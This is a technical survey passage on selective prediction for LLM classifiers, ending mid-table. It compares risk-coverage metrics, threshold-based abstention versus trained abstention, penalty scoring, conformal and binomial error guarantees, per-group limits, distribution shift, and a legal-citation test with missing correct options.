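| Cases accepted | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalised risk, A | Generalised risk, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
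| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.30 (AURC)** | **0.15 (AURC)** | **0.11 (AUGRC)** | **0.11 (AUGRC)** |

By AURC, B is twice as good as A, but by AUGRC they are equal. Almost all of the difference comes from A's error at rank 1, which adds 0.29 to A's AURC but only 0.10 to its AUGRC. A's error at rank 10 adds 0.01 to both.

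AUGRC also has a simple relationship with accuracy and with AUROC, the probability that a correct label outscores an incorrect one:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Both systems have an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.5, for which the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.10. The sum gives 0.11 because ten cases make a coarse curve, and the difference disappears as the number of cases grows. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that two confidence scores attached to the same labels have the same accuracy, so AUGRC must rank them as AUROC does. AUGRC adds information to AUROC only when the labels differ too.

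### Is the weight on confident errors a flaw?

Traub and colleagues argue for averaging generalised risk, rather than selective risk, across thresholds. Selective risk is the error rate among cases accepted at a particular threshold, so it suits a patient who wants to know how reliable an accepted label is. Generalised risk is the probability that any incoming case will end in an undetected error, which is what someone needs to know when comparing methods before choosing a threshold.

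Their other objection is that AURC can improve when a system gets worse. Suppose system C makes three errors in ten cases, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. It is less accurate than A (70% against 80%), and its ranking separates errors from correct answers less well (an AUROC of 0.43 against 0.50). Yet its AURC is better (0.26 against 0.30), while its AUGRC is worse (0.18 against 0.11).

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one system was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors, yet had a worse AURC. Only four of the better system's 446 errors caused the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. The most confident errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test data. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods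 on five of six image datasets.

AURC gives extra weight to high-confidence errors even when the test set is large. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that as the test set grows, an error's weight approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. This weight is about 0.7 at the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the top 1% and 6.9 at the top 0.1%, and it has no upper limit. In AUGRC the corresponding weight is G, which never exceeds 1.

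A high-stakes user may still want confident errors to count heavily, because raising the threshold does not remove them. A clinic that lets the program decide only the 30% of messages it is surest about should prefer system C to system A. C makes no errors on those messages, while A gets one in three wrong, so the ranking that Traub and colleagues call a flaw is correct for this clinic.

At 90% coverage, A is the better system, with a selective risk of 11% against B's 22%, but B still has the better AURC. This is possible because AURC weights all coverage levels equally, including levels the clinic would never use. A clinic worried about confident errors would do better to measure selective risk at the coverage it plans to use, then have a clinician read the most confident errors one by one. The clinician can also find out whether the classifier or the reference label was wrong, which the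 area under a curve can't show.

### Judging a system at its operating threshold

A deployed system runs at one threshold, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can be a poor guide to its performance there. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on two scientific labelling tasks. Each model split a claim or question into conditions, and a separate small model checked them against the evidence and supplied the confidence score. On SciFact, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, AURC was between 0.22 and 0.23 for every model, but at 80% coverage about half of the accepted labels were wrong. AURC averages the error rate over all coverage levels, and the average was low because of lower error rates at coverage levels so small that few users would choose them.

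On PubMedQA, which asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" answers to biomedical questions, abstaining on the least confident cases made things worse.

| PubMedQA | Selective risk, all cases | At 90% coverage | At 80% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

The other three models also had a higher selective risk at 90% and 80% coverage than on all cases. At these two coverage levels, the only ones reported, the PubMedQA figures do not support Abdaljalil and colleagues' conclusion that abstention substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage and matters more than the choice of model. Choosing Flan-T5 over GPT-5.2 lowered the error rate by about 20 points at either level, while abstaining raised it for both models. The areas alone would not show that, on this task, using the confidence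 score sent the wrong cases for review.

Areas from different studies are also hard to compare, because the method of calculation can change the area even when the classifier stays the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its AURC starts at a coverage of 1/n instead of 0, and that pooling the predictions from five rounds of testing gives a different area from averaging the five separate areas.

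For a deployed system, an evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and report coverage and selective risk on another. If the system has a target error rate, the evaluator can also measure how far the actual rate is from the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds for a range of target error rates and averages the gap between each target and the rate on the test set. For example, a system tuned for a 5% error rate that gets 8% of its test decisions wrong has a gap of three percentage points.

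The number of accepted cases also affects how precisely the clinic can estimate selective risk. With 21 errors in 700 accepted messages, the measured selective risk is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 4.5%. The clinic would need a different calculation to guarantee a limit on the true rate.

### Comparing systems at equal coverage

Some developers train the model itself to say "I don't know", so that it needs no separate threshold. Training fixes the share of questions such a model answers, so comparing it with other systems can easily mislead. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but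 the second also answers 72% of all questions correctly, against about 5% for the first. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

The solution is to set the threshold so that the thresholded system answers the same share of questions as the one trained to abstain, and then compare selective risk. Zhang and colleagues did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They tested three ways of training a model to abstain: R-Tuning, which fine-tunes it on examples labelled with its own uncertainty, and TruthRL and UCPO, which use reinforcement learning. They compared these with thresholds set on the original model and on a version trained only to answer correctly. The table gives the average selective risk when a probe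 of the model's internal activity supplied the confidence score.

| | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained to abstain | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model with a threshold | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy-trained model with a threshold | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

Even the original model with a threshold did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL beat the original model with a threshold but narrowly lost to the accuracy-trained version. Across three variants of TruthRL, the accuracy-trained version had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Nearly all of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

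To find out where TruthRL's advantage over the original model came from, Zhang and colleagues split selective risk into parts. At coverage c,

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all cases. G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of cases answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model would have got wrong.

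Suppose the original model gets 30 of 100 cases wrong. After training, the model answers 80 cases and abstains on 20, of which the original would have got 12 wrong. Among the 80, training corrects a net 4 errors. That leaves 30 − 4 − 12 = 14 errors among the 80 answers, a selective risk of 17.5%. The formula gives the same result, 0.375 − 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.175.

When token probabilities served as the confidence score, 59% of the original model's abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. The original model's figure rose to about 85% when the score instead measured how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. So TruthRL had learned to answer better, but it was no better at choosing when to abstain than the original model with a threshold on this second score.

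A threshold is also easier to adjust than a reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five points. A clinic that loses half its nurses can change a threshold the same day. Zhang and colleagues tested small models on open factual questions, so their results may not carry over to frontier models or to triage, but any comparison still needs to be made at equal coverage.

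Prompting a model to abstain can also lower its error rate while withholding many correct answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on obscure factual questions and required a best guess whenever the model abstained, which shows whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. When the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of questions and got 22% of those wrong. A threshold on the model's stated confidence let through 56% of answers, of which 32% were wrong. The prompt produced a lower error rate but withheld 53% of the answers the model would have got right, compared with 18% for the threshold. An evaluator can likewise require a best guess from an LLM classifier that abstains, and use it only for scoring.

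### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If an evaluation counts only correct labels, an abstention scores the same as an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so optimising for the benchmark produces models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers only as right or wrong. An LLM classifier always chooses from a list of options, and the incentive is strongest there because, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes, even a random choice from a list beats abstaining.

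Suppose two classifiers each assign one of three triage labels to 100 patient messages. Both get the same 82 right and can do no better than chance on the other 18. The first abstains on those 18, while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 12 wrong. Over all 100 messages, the second has an accuracy of 88% and the first 82%, although the second gave 12 patients the wrong label and the first gave none.

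Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds t. Some exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

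| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Careful classifier | Guessing classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82 | 76 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 82 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 82 | −20 |

The last row is Chow's rule for C = 10 and R = 1. A correct label saves the review cost of 1, and a wrong label costs 9 more than a review. An organisation that knows its costs can therefore set the penalty at (C − R)/R. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match every penalty to real-world harm, and care more about stating the threshold in the instructions so that the model can follow it.

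Models do not follow a stated threshold well. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that in later work by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a system that always abstains. Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt included the probability that the model's answer was right.

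Frequent abstention is weak evidence that a model's abstention depends on how harmful an error would be. An evaluator can test this by running the same cases at several stated thresholds and checking that the share of cases it decides falls as the threshold rises. A model that declines a case at one threshold should also decline it at every higher threshold.

Putting the threshold in the program instead guarantees this consistency, but it still relies on scores calibrated for the cases being decided. Moon calibrated the models' self-check scores on one set of questions and applied the calibration to another. Applying a threshold of 0.75 to the resulting scores did worse than letting the models decide when to abstain with the "I abstain" line.

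Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar limit with Qwen3-14B. They scored a correct answer as 1 − τ, a wrong one as −τ and an abstention as 0, which is the same rule on a different scale. The average score is then

coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

so a system beats constant abstention only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. Reinforcement learning on this score gave no consistent improvement, though the training runs were short. Training a separate copy of the model to judge the answers worked better. On trivia questions like those used in training, it raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut selective risk from 23% to 14.5%, compared with a calibrated self-check. On a different set of questions, it still beat the self-check but scored below a system that never answers.

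## Guarantees on the error rate among accepted cases

A clinic that checks 50 accepted labels and finds no mistakes may have been lucky. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would pass the same check about once in 13 times. With more labelled cases, the clinic can make a stronger statement, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of accepted labels are wrong". Statisticians call the labelled cases used for this calibration cases, although the method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated.

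### How many cases a guarantee needs

Suppose the clinic fixes its threshold in advance, and n calibration cases pass it. If the true error rate among accepted cases were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the n cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So if the clinic finds no errors in 299 accepted cases, it can certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. A classifier with a true error rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing this test. Only accepted cases count, so at 70% coverage the clinic would have to label about 430 messages.

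When some of the n labels are wrong, the clinic can use an exact binomial test. With e errors, it can certify a limit α if

Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, for i = 0 to e

The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α, and δ is the tolerated chance of a false certificate, here 0.05. The table gives the number of accepted cases needed.

| Errors found | Limit of 5% | Limit of 2% | Limit of 1% |
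| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

The clinic described earlier, with 21 errors in 700 accepted messages, can certify only that its error rate is below about 4.3%. Very small samples support only much looser limits. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) could not certify any limit below 50% on wrong answers, partly because it had only 18 to 22 relevant cases for each test. Even 20 cases with no errors support a limit no lower than 14%.

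The test assumes that the cases are independent. Three messages from one patient about the same illness give the clinic less information than messages from three patients, so using one message per patient is safer.

### Choosing among several thresholds

Most clinics will want the lowest threshold that meets the limit, and will try several on the same cases. Each threshold they test is another chance to pass by luck. If 20 thresholds all had true error rates just above the limit, and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Nearby thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

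Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured this effect with a neural network that reads heart signals and silences alarms it classifies as false. They allowed at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be genuine. When they simply chose a threshold that met this limit on the calibration data, it exceeded the limit on new data in two-thirds of runs. When they tested every candidate threshold at 95% confidence without correcting for the number of candidates, 3 of the 14 runs that produced a certificate still exceeded the limit.

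*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard remedy, which is to treat each threshold as a separate hypothesis to test. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each one has to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which takes 597 error-free accepted cases instead of 299.

Testing more candidates can therefore produce fewer certificates. Syed and Yasaei started with 885 combinations of two thresholds, one for the probability that the alarm was genuine and one for signal quality. In their stricter test, they chose a combination on one part of the data and certified it on another. They got a certificate in 1 of 15 runs with the full list, and in 8 of 15 when they also used the first part of the data to shorten the list. They devised the rule for shortening the list after seeing the full list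 do badly, so it needs testing on other data.

The clinic can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the thresholds in advance, testing each at the full 5% significance level, and stopping at the first failure. To get a false certificate, it would have to pass the first threshold in the order whose true error rate exceeds the limit. The calibration data don't affect which threshold that is, so the risk of a false certificate is at most 5% however many thresholds the clinic lists. The table shows a hypothetical example with a 5% limit on the error rate.

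| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 200 | 3 | 0.9% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 400 | 11 | 1.9% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 22 | 7.6% | Fail, stop |
| 0.85 | 750 | 26 | 2.8% | Not tested |

The clinic can use the threshold of 0.95 but not 0.85, even though 0.85 would have passed on its own. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would have required each to pass at 1.25%, and only 0.98 would have done so.

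The sequence of thresholds should start with one that accepts enough cases to test. When Syed and Yasaei began with the strictest threshold, 15 of 18 runs stopped immediately because that threshold silenced no alarms, which left nothing to test. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considered only thresholds that at least 20 cases passed. For an error limit of 1%, the first threshold should accept at least 299 cases, and an earlier batch of unlabelled messages is enough to find one that does.

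### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, offers a different kind of guarantee. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, 1 − α:

1. For each of n calibration cases, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest, and let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
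3. For a new case, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.88, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.12. A message with probabilities of 0.81 for "emergency", 0.15 for "same day" and 0.04 for "routine" gets the set {emergency, same day}. The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

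A clinic could act when the set contains one label and refer the message to a nurse otherwise. But the 90% is an average over all messages, not just those with one label. If the clinic acts on 20% of messages and all the failures are among them, half of its decisions are wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from sets that miss the right label to other kinds of loss. Their theorem requires that no case's loss ever rises when the threshold becomes stricter. The share of all cases that the classifier accepts and gets wrong meets this condition, because a stricter threshold can only remove errors. The clinic takes the least strict threshold for which

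(errors among accepted cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, it can allow up to 19 accepted errors.

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, does not meet the condition because it can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose one of 10 accepted labels is wrong, a rate of 10%. If a slightly stricter threshold removes the wrong label, the rate drops to zero, but if it removes a correct one, the rate rises to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such a loss, the rule's expected loss can be close to the maximum whatever limit the user sets. *Learn then Test* avoids this problem because it tests each threshold separately.

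Other methods keep the simpler rule but provide a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) guarantees the error limit only as the number of calibration cases grows without bound. With two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a limit of 15%, its method accepted 58.7% of answers to medical exam questions, with an average error rate of 13.8%. A cautious finite-sample bound accepted about 7 percentage points fewer.

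*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the possible excess over the limit depends on how much the result changes when one case is removed. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration cases, the estimated excess was 0.6 percentage points. That hardly matters for a limit of 10%, but would turn a limit of 1% into 1.6%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that with m thresholds and n cases, the excess is on the order of √(log m / n), so testing many thresholds requires a large sample here too.

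Conformal risk control keeps the risk below the limit only on average over all possible calibration samples, so a clinic with an unlucky sample may get a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. The binomial test limits the chance of this to 5%.

### Limits that no method can meet

Sometimes the classifier makes too many errors for the limit. If its error rate on all cases is μ and the limit is α, Kotte shows that any method has to abstain on at least

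(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of cases when μ is above α. Suppose a classifier gets 110 of 1,000 messages wrong and the limit is 1%. Even a perfect confidence score, which ranked every correct label above every wrong one, could accept only the 890 correct labels and about nine wrong ones. The clinic would have to refer at least 10.1% of messages to nurses. Real scores rank less well, so the actual share would be higher.

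Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, using 90% confidence and limits of up to 20% on the error rate among accepted cases. Kotte could certify between 51 and 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, depending on the statistical bound. On two sets of exam questions, the models were wrong 33% and 52% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% limit would have required abstaining on at least 26% and 46% of questions, respectively.

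The choice of bound explains some of the failures. Hoeffding's bound, the weakest of the three, applies to any loss between 0 and 1, so it makes no use of the fact that a label is either right or wrong. At 95% confidence, Kotte's version would need more than 18,000 error-free cases to certify an error rate of at most 1%, compared with 299 for the exact binomial test.

More accurate models can meet strict limits. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected answers to competition maths problems from five 8-billion-parameter models, and 4.3% of the answers were wrong. Their system accepted an answer when repeated attempts at the problem agreed with it. It certified a limit of 1% in all 15 splits of the data, with an average coverage of 72%, and a limit of 0.5% in 5 of the 15. The models' own confidence scores ranked answers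 better than chance but never yielded a certified limit, even at 2%.

These results are somewhat optimistic. The five models answered the same 500 problems, so the answers were not independent. A stricter procedure that also accounted for how the researchers had chosen their acceptance rules certified the 1% limit in only a quarter of repeats and never certified the 0.5% limit.

### Why a certificate also needs a minimum coverage

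A system that refers every case to a person makes no errors among accepted cases, so it meets any limit on that error rate. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) reports that a conventional classifier for sorting security alerts met its error limit in one training run by never acting on an alert. This did not recur in 20 retrainings, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

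Li's limit α applies to the share of all alerts that the system handles wrongly, which equals coverage times selective risk (the error rate among accepted cases). With a limit of 2%, a system that acts on 4% of alerts can be wrong on half of the alerts it acts on. Li therefore also requires a minimum coverage ρ, which keeps selective risk to at most α/ρ. For example, a limit of 1% with a minimum coverage of 50% keeps selective risk to at most 2%.

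The clinic can certify coverage without labels. If its classifier accepts 700 of 1,000 new messages, coverage is at least 67% with 97.5% confidence. For 95% confidence in coverage and error rate together, the clinic would also test the error rate at 97.5% confidence, which takes 368 error-free accepted cases instead of 299.

### Guarantees for each class

Even with a minimum coverage requirement, a useless classifier can meet the limit on the error rate. If 0.5% of messages are emergencies, a program that always answers "not an emergency" has full coverage and an error rate of 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit, but it misses every emergency.

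Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because common classes dominate the calibration scores. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested it with conventional classifiers on 15 datasets with a rare class, such as fraud or equipment failure. The prediction sets met their overall target for containing the right label, but on the most unbalanced data they contained it for fewer than 1% of rare cases. Calculating q separately for each class, using only that class's calibration cases, raised the share of rare cases whose sets contained the right label by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

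The clinic could then promise that the set includes "emergency" for at least 99% of true emergencies. It would need at least 99 emergencies among its calibration cases. With fewer, the position in step 2 is past the end of the list, so every set has to include "emergency". If 0.5% of messages are emergencies, the clinic would have to label about 20,000 randomly chosen messages to get that many, unless it can find past emergencies in its records.

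### Guarantees for each group

Like overall accuracy, a limit on the overall error rate among accepted cases can hide a high error rate in a small group of patients. Suppose a classifier accepts 10,000 messages, 500 of them from patients who write in a second language.

| | Accepted | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-language patients | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 150 | 1.6% |
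| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Syed and Yasaei found a similar gap in their alarm data. About 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse signal. Of the silenced alarms in this group, 7.5% were genuine, compared with 2.9% of those with all signals present. The overall rate met the 5% limit in all three repetitions, but the rate for this group exceeded it in two.

A guarantee for each group requires enough cases from that group. To certify an error rate of at most 1% in each of ten groups, with a Bonferroni correction, the clinic would need 528 error-free accepted cases per group, or 5,280 in total. If one group supplies only 5% of messages, the clinic should sample that group more heavily, because a random sample would need over 10,000 accepted messages to include enough from that group.

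Guarantees for each group also reduce coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) divided multiple-choice questions by topic and difficulty and gave each group its own threshold. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. On school science questions, group thresholds eliminated the violations for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, Qwen abstained on every question, and Llama's error rate still slightly exceeded the limit in one group. The method corrects for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds it tries in each, so the measured results are better evidence than its formal guarantee.

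### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and new cases are drawn at random from the same population. A new hospital, a flu season or a model update can break this assumption.

A change in the mix of patients is enough to raise the error rate among accepted messages. In the example above, if the share of accepted messages from second-language patients grows from 5% to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 3.3%. A clinic that knows the new shares can reweight its calibration cases, counting each one from a second-language patient four times and each of the others 0.84 times. A clinic that has certified the same limit for every group does not need to reweight, because the limit holds for any mix of those groups.

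Reweighting is much harder when the clinic does not know how the population has changed. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to certify both an error limit and a minimum coverage. They prove that if the clinic knows only that no kind of case has become more than, say, five times as common, in general no amount of data is enough to certify both. A certificate becomes possible if the clinic can divide cases into fixed categories and assume that only their shares have changed. The clinic can then use labelled cases from the old population to certify the error rate and unlabelled cases from the new one to certify coverage.

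The method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it was given the exact weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was false. In a test on real data, where the questions shifted from Wikipedia articles to news, the method issued no certificate.

When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another without accounting for the change, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result also failed to meet the limit in 14. Overall error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%, so meeting the limit would have required abstaining on at least a third of cases. A monitor that released the system's labels only while the evidence indicated that the error rate was within the limit had no violations, but it was given the correct label for every case, including those on which the system abstained.

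Most clinics lack correct labels for the messages the classifier accepts, because nurses label only the ones it refers to them. The clinic therefore has to audit a random sample of accepted messages. Checking the error rate every week creates the same problem as trying many thresholds, since each check is another chance to pass by luck. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) addresses this with a bound, calculated over a window of recent cases, that remains valid however often the user checks. A clinic that audits 25 accepted messages a week would take 12 weeks to collect 299, so a sudden change could go unnoticed for some time.

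## Recognising cases with no correct answer among the options

A classifier can have two reasons to abstain. It may be likely to mislabel a case that an expert could decide, or nobody could decide the case because a necessary fact is missing or none of the options fits. The patient's message that breaks off after "I have had this for forty minutes and" is an example of the second kind, which even a better model could not decide.

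A confidence threshold can miss cases where no option is correct, because the probabilities cover only the listed options. Suppose an LLM assigns a probability of 0.08 to the key for gout, 0.01 to the key for each of two other diagnoses, and 0.90 to tokens outside the list. Renormalizing over the three diagnoses gives gout a probability of 0.80, although together they received only 0.10 before renormalization. Decision models have the same weakness. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) points out that a forced answer can get a high probability just because it is the least implausible option.

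### Building a test from cases with known answers

In a missing-option test, the tester takes a case with a known label, replaces that label with a wrong one, and adds an option such as "none of these", which is now correct. In a missing-fact test, the tester deletes a decisive fact from the case and adds an option such as "cannot be determined". Some cases should get the extra option but stay otherwise unchanged, so that choosing it is a mistake. The test then gives two error rates:

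wrong-pick rate = (undecidable cases that get a label) / (all undecidable cases)

false-abstention rate = (decidable cases on which the classifier abstains) / (all decidable cases)

Neither rate means much without the other, because a classifier that always abstains has a wrong-pick rate of zero.

### When the correct legal authority is missing

American judges often cite an earlier case and add a short summary of its holding, meaning what that court decided. In the CaseHOLD benchmark, the summary is removed and a model must pick it from five candidates. To test models on items with no correct option, Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, randomly chose 1,670 of the 5,314 test items and replaced the correct holding in each with a similarly worded one from another case. Demir also gave every item a sixth option, stating that none of the listed holdings was correct.

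Four decision models and six generative LLMs took the test in October 2026. The accuracy column is for the original five-option task.

| | Type | Accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
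| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A model's accuracy on the original task poorly predicts how often it will pick an option when the correct one is missing. Gemini and pplx-decider both had 88% accuracy, but pplx-decider picked a holding in 57% of the undecidable items and Gemini in 38%.

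Demir concludes that the two kinds of model fail in opposite ways, since generative models rarely abstain and Jev often does. This describes Jev better than decision models in general, because the other three decision models had wrong-pick rates between 41% and 61%, all higher than Gemini's.

Jev's low wrong-pick rate also did not lead to many fewer wrong citations overall. The wrong-pick rate leaves out items where the correct holding was available and the model chose another. Demir's figures imply roughly these counts:

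| | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct holding missing, model picked one anyway | 503 | 631 |
| Correct holding present, model picked another | 460 | 364 |
| All wrong citations | 963 | 995 |
| Correct holding present, model abstained | 955 | 153 |

Jev made about 3% fewer wrong citations than Gemini but abstained unnecessarily six times as often. The right answer was missing from 31% of items here. If it were missing from fewer than about a quarter of items, Gemini would make fewer wrong citations than Jev.

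Decision models do have the advantage of letting users adjust how readily the models abstain. By default, pplx-decider abstains only when "none" is the most probable of the six options, but users can set a lower probability threshold. With the threshold set to match Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2%, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the undecidable items, up from 43.5% but still below Gemini's 62.2%. When matched to the false-abstention rate of each of the other five generative models, both pplx-decider and d1-ultra recognised more undecidable items than that model.

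### What a wrong citation costs

Demir scores each system by

cost = k × (wrong citations) + (reviews)

where a review is an item that the system flags for a person although the correct holding was present. The number k is how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong citation, much like the ratio of error cost to review cost in Chow's rule. Demir knows of no measured value for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

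The study tests three ways of combining a decision model with a generative one:

- Veto: accept the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" exceeds a threshold.
- Agreement gate: accept an answer only if both models choose it.
- Decision model first: accept the decision model's answer if its top probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise ask the generative model.

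Demir set the thresholds on 30% of the items and reported results on the other 70%. The table gives costs per 100 items for Gemini alone and for Gemini with pplx-decider as an agreement gate. The last row is a baseline in which a lawyer checks everything.

| | Wrong citations | Reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
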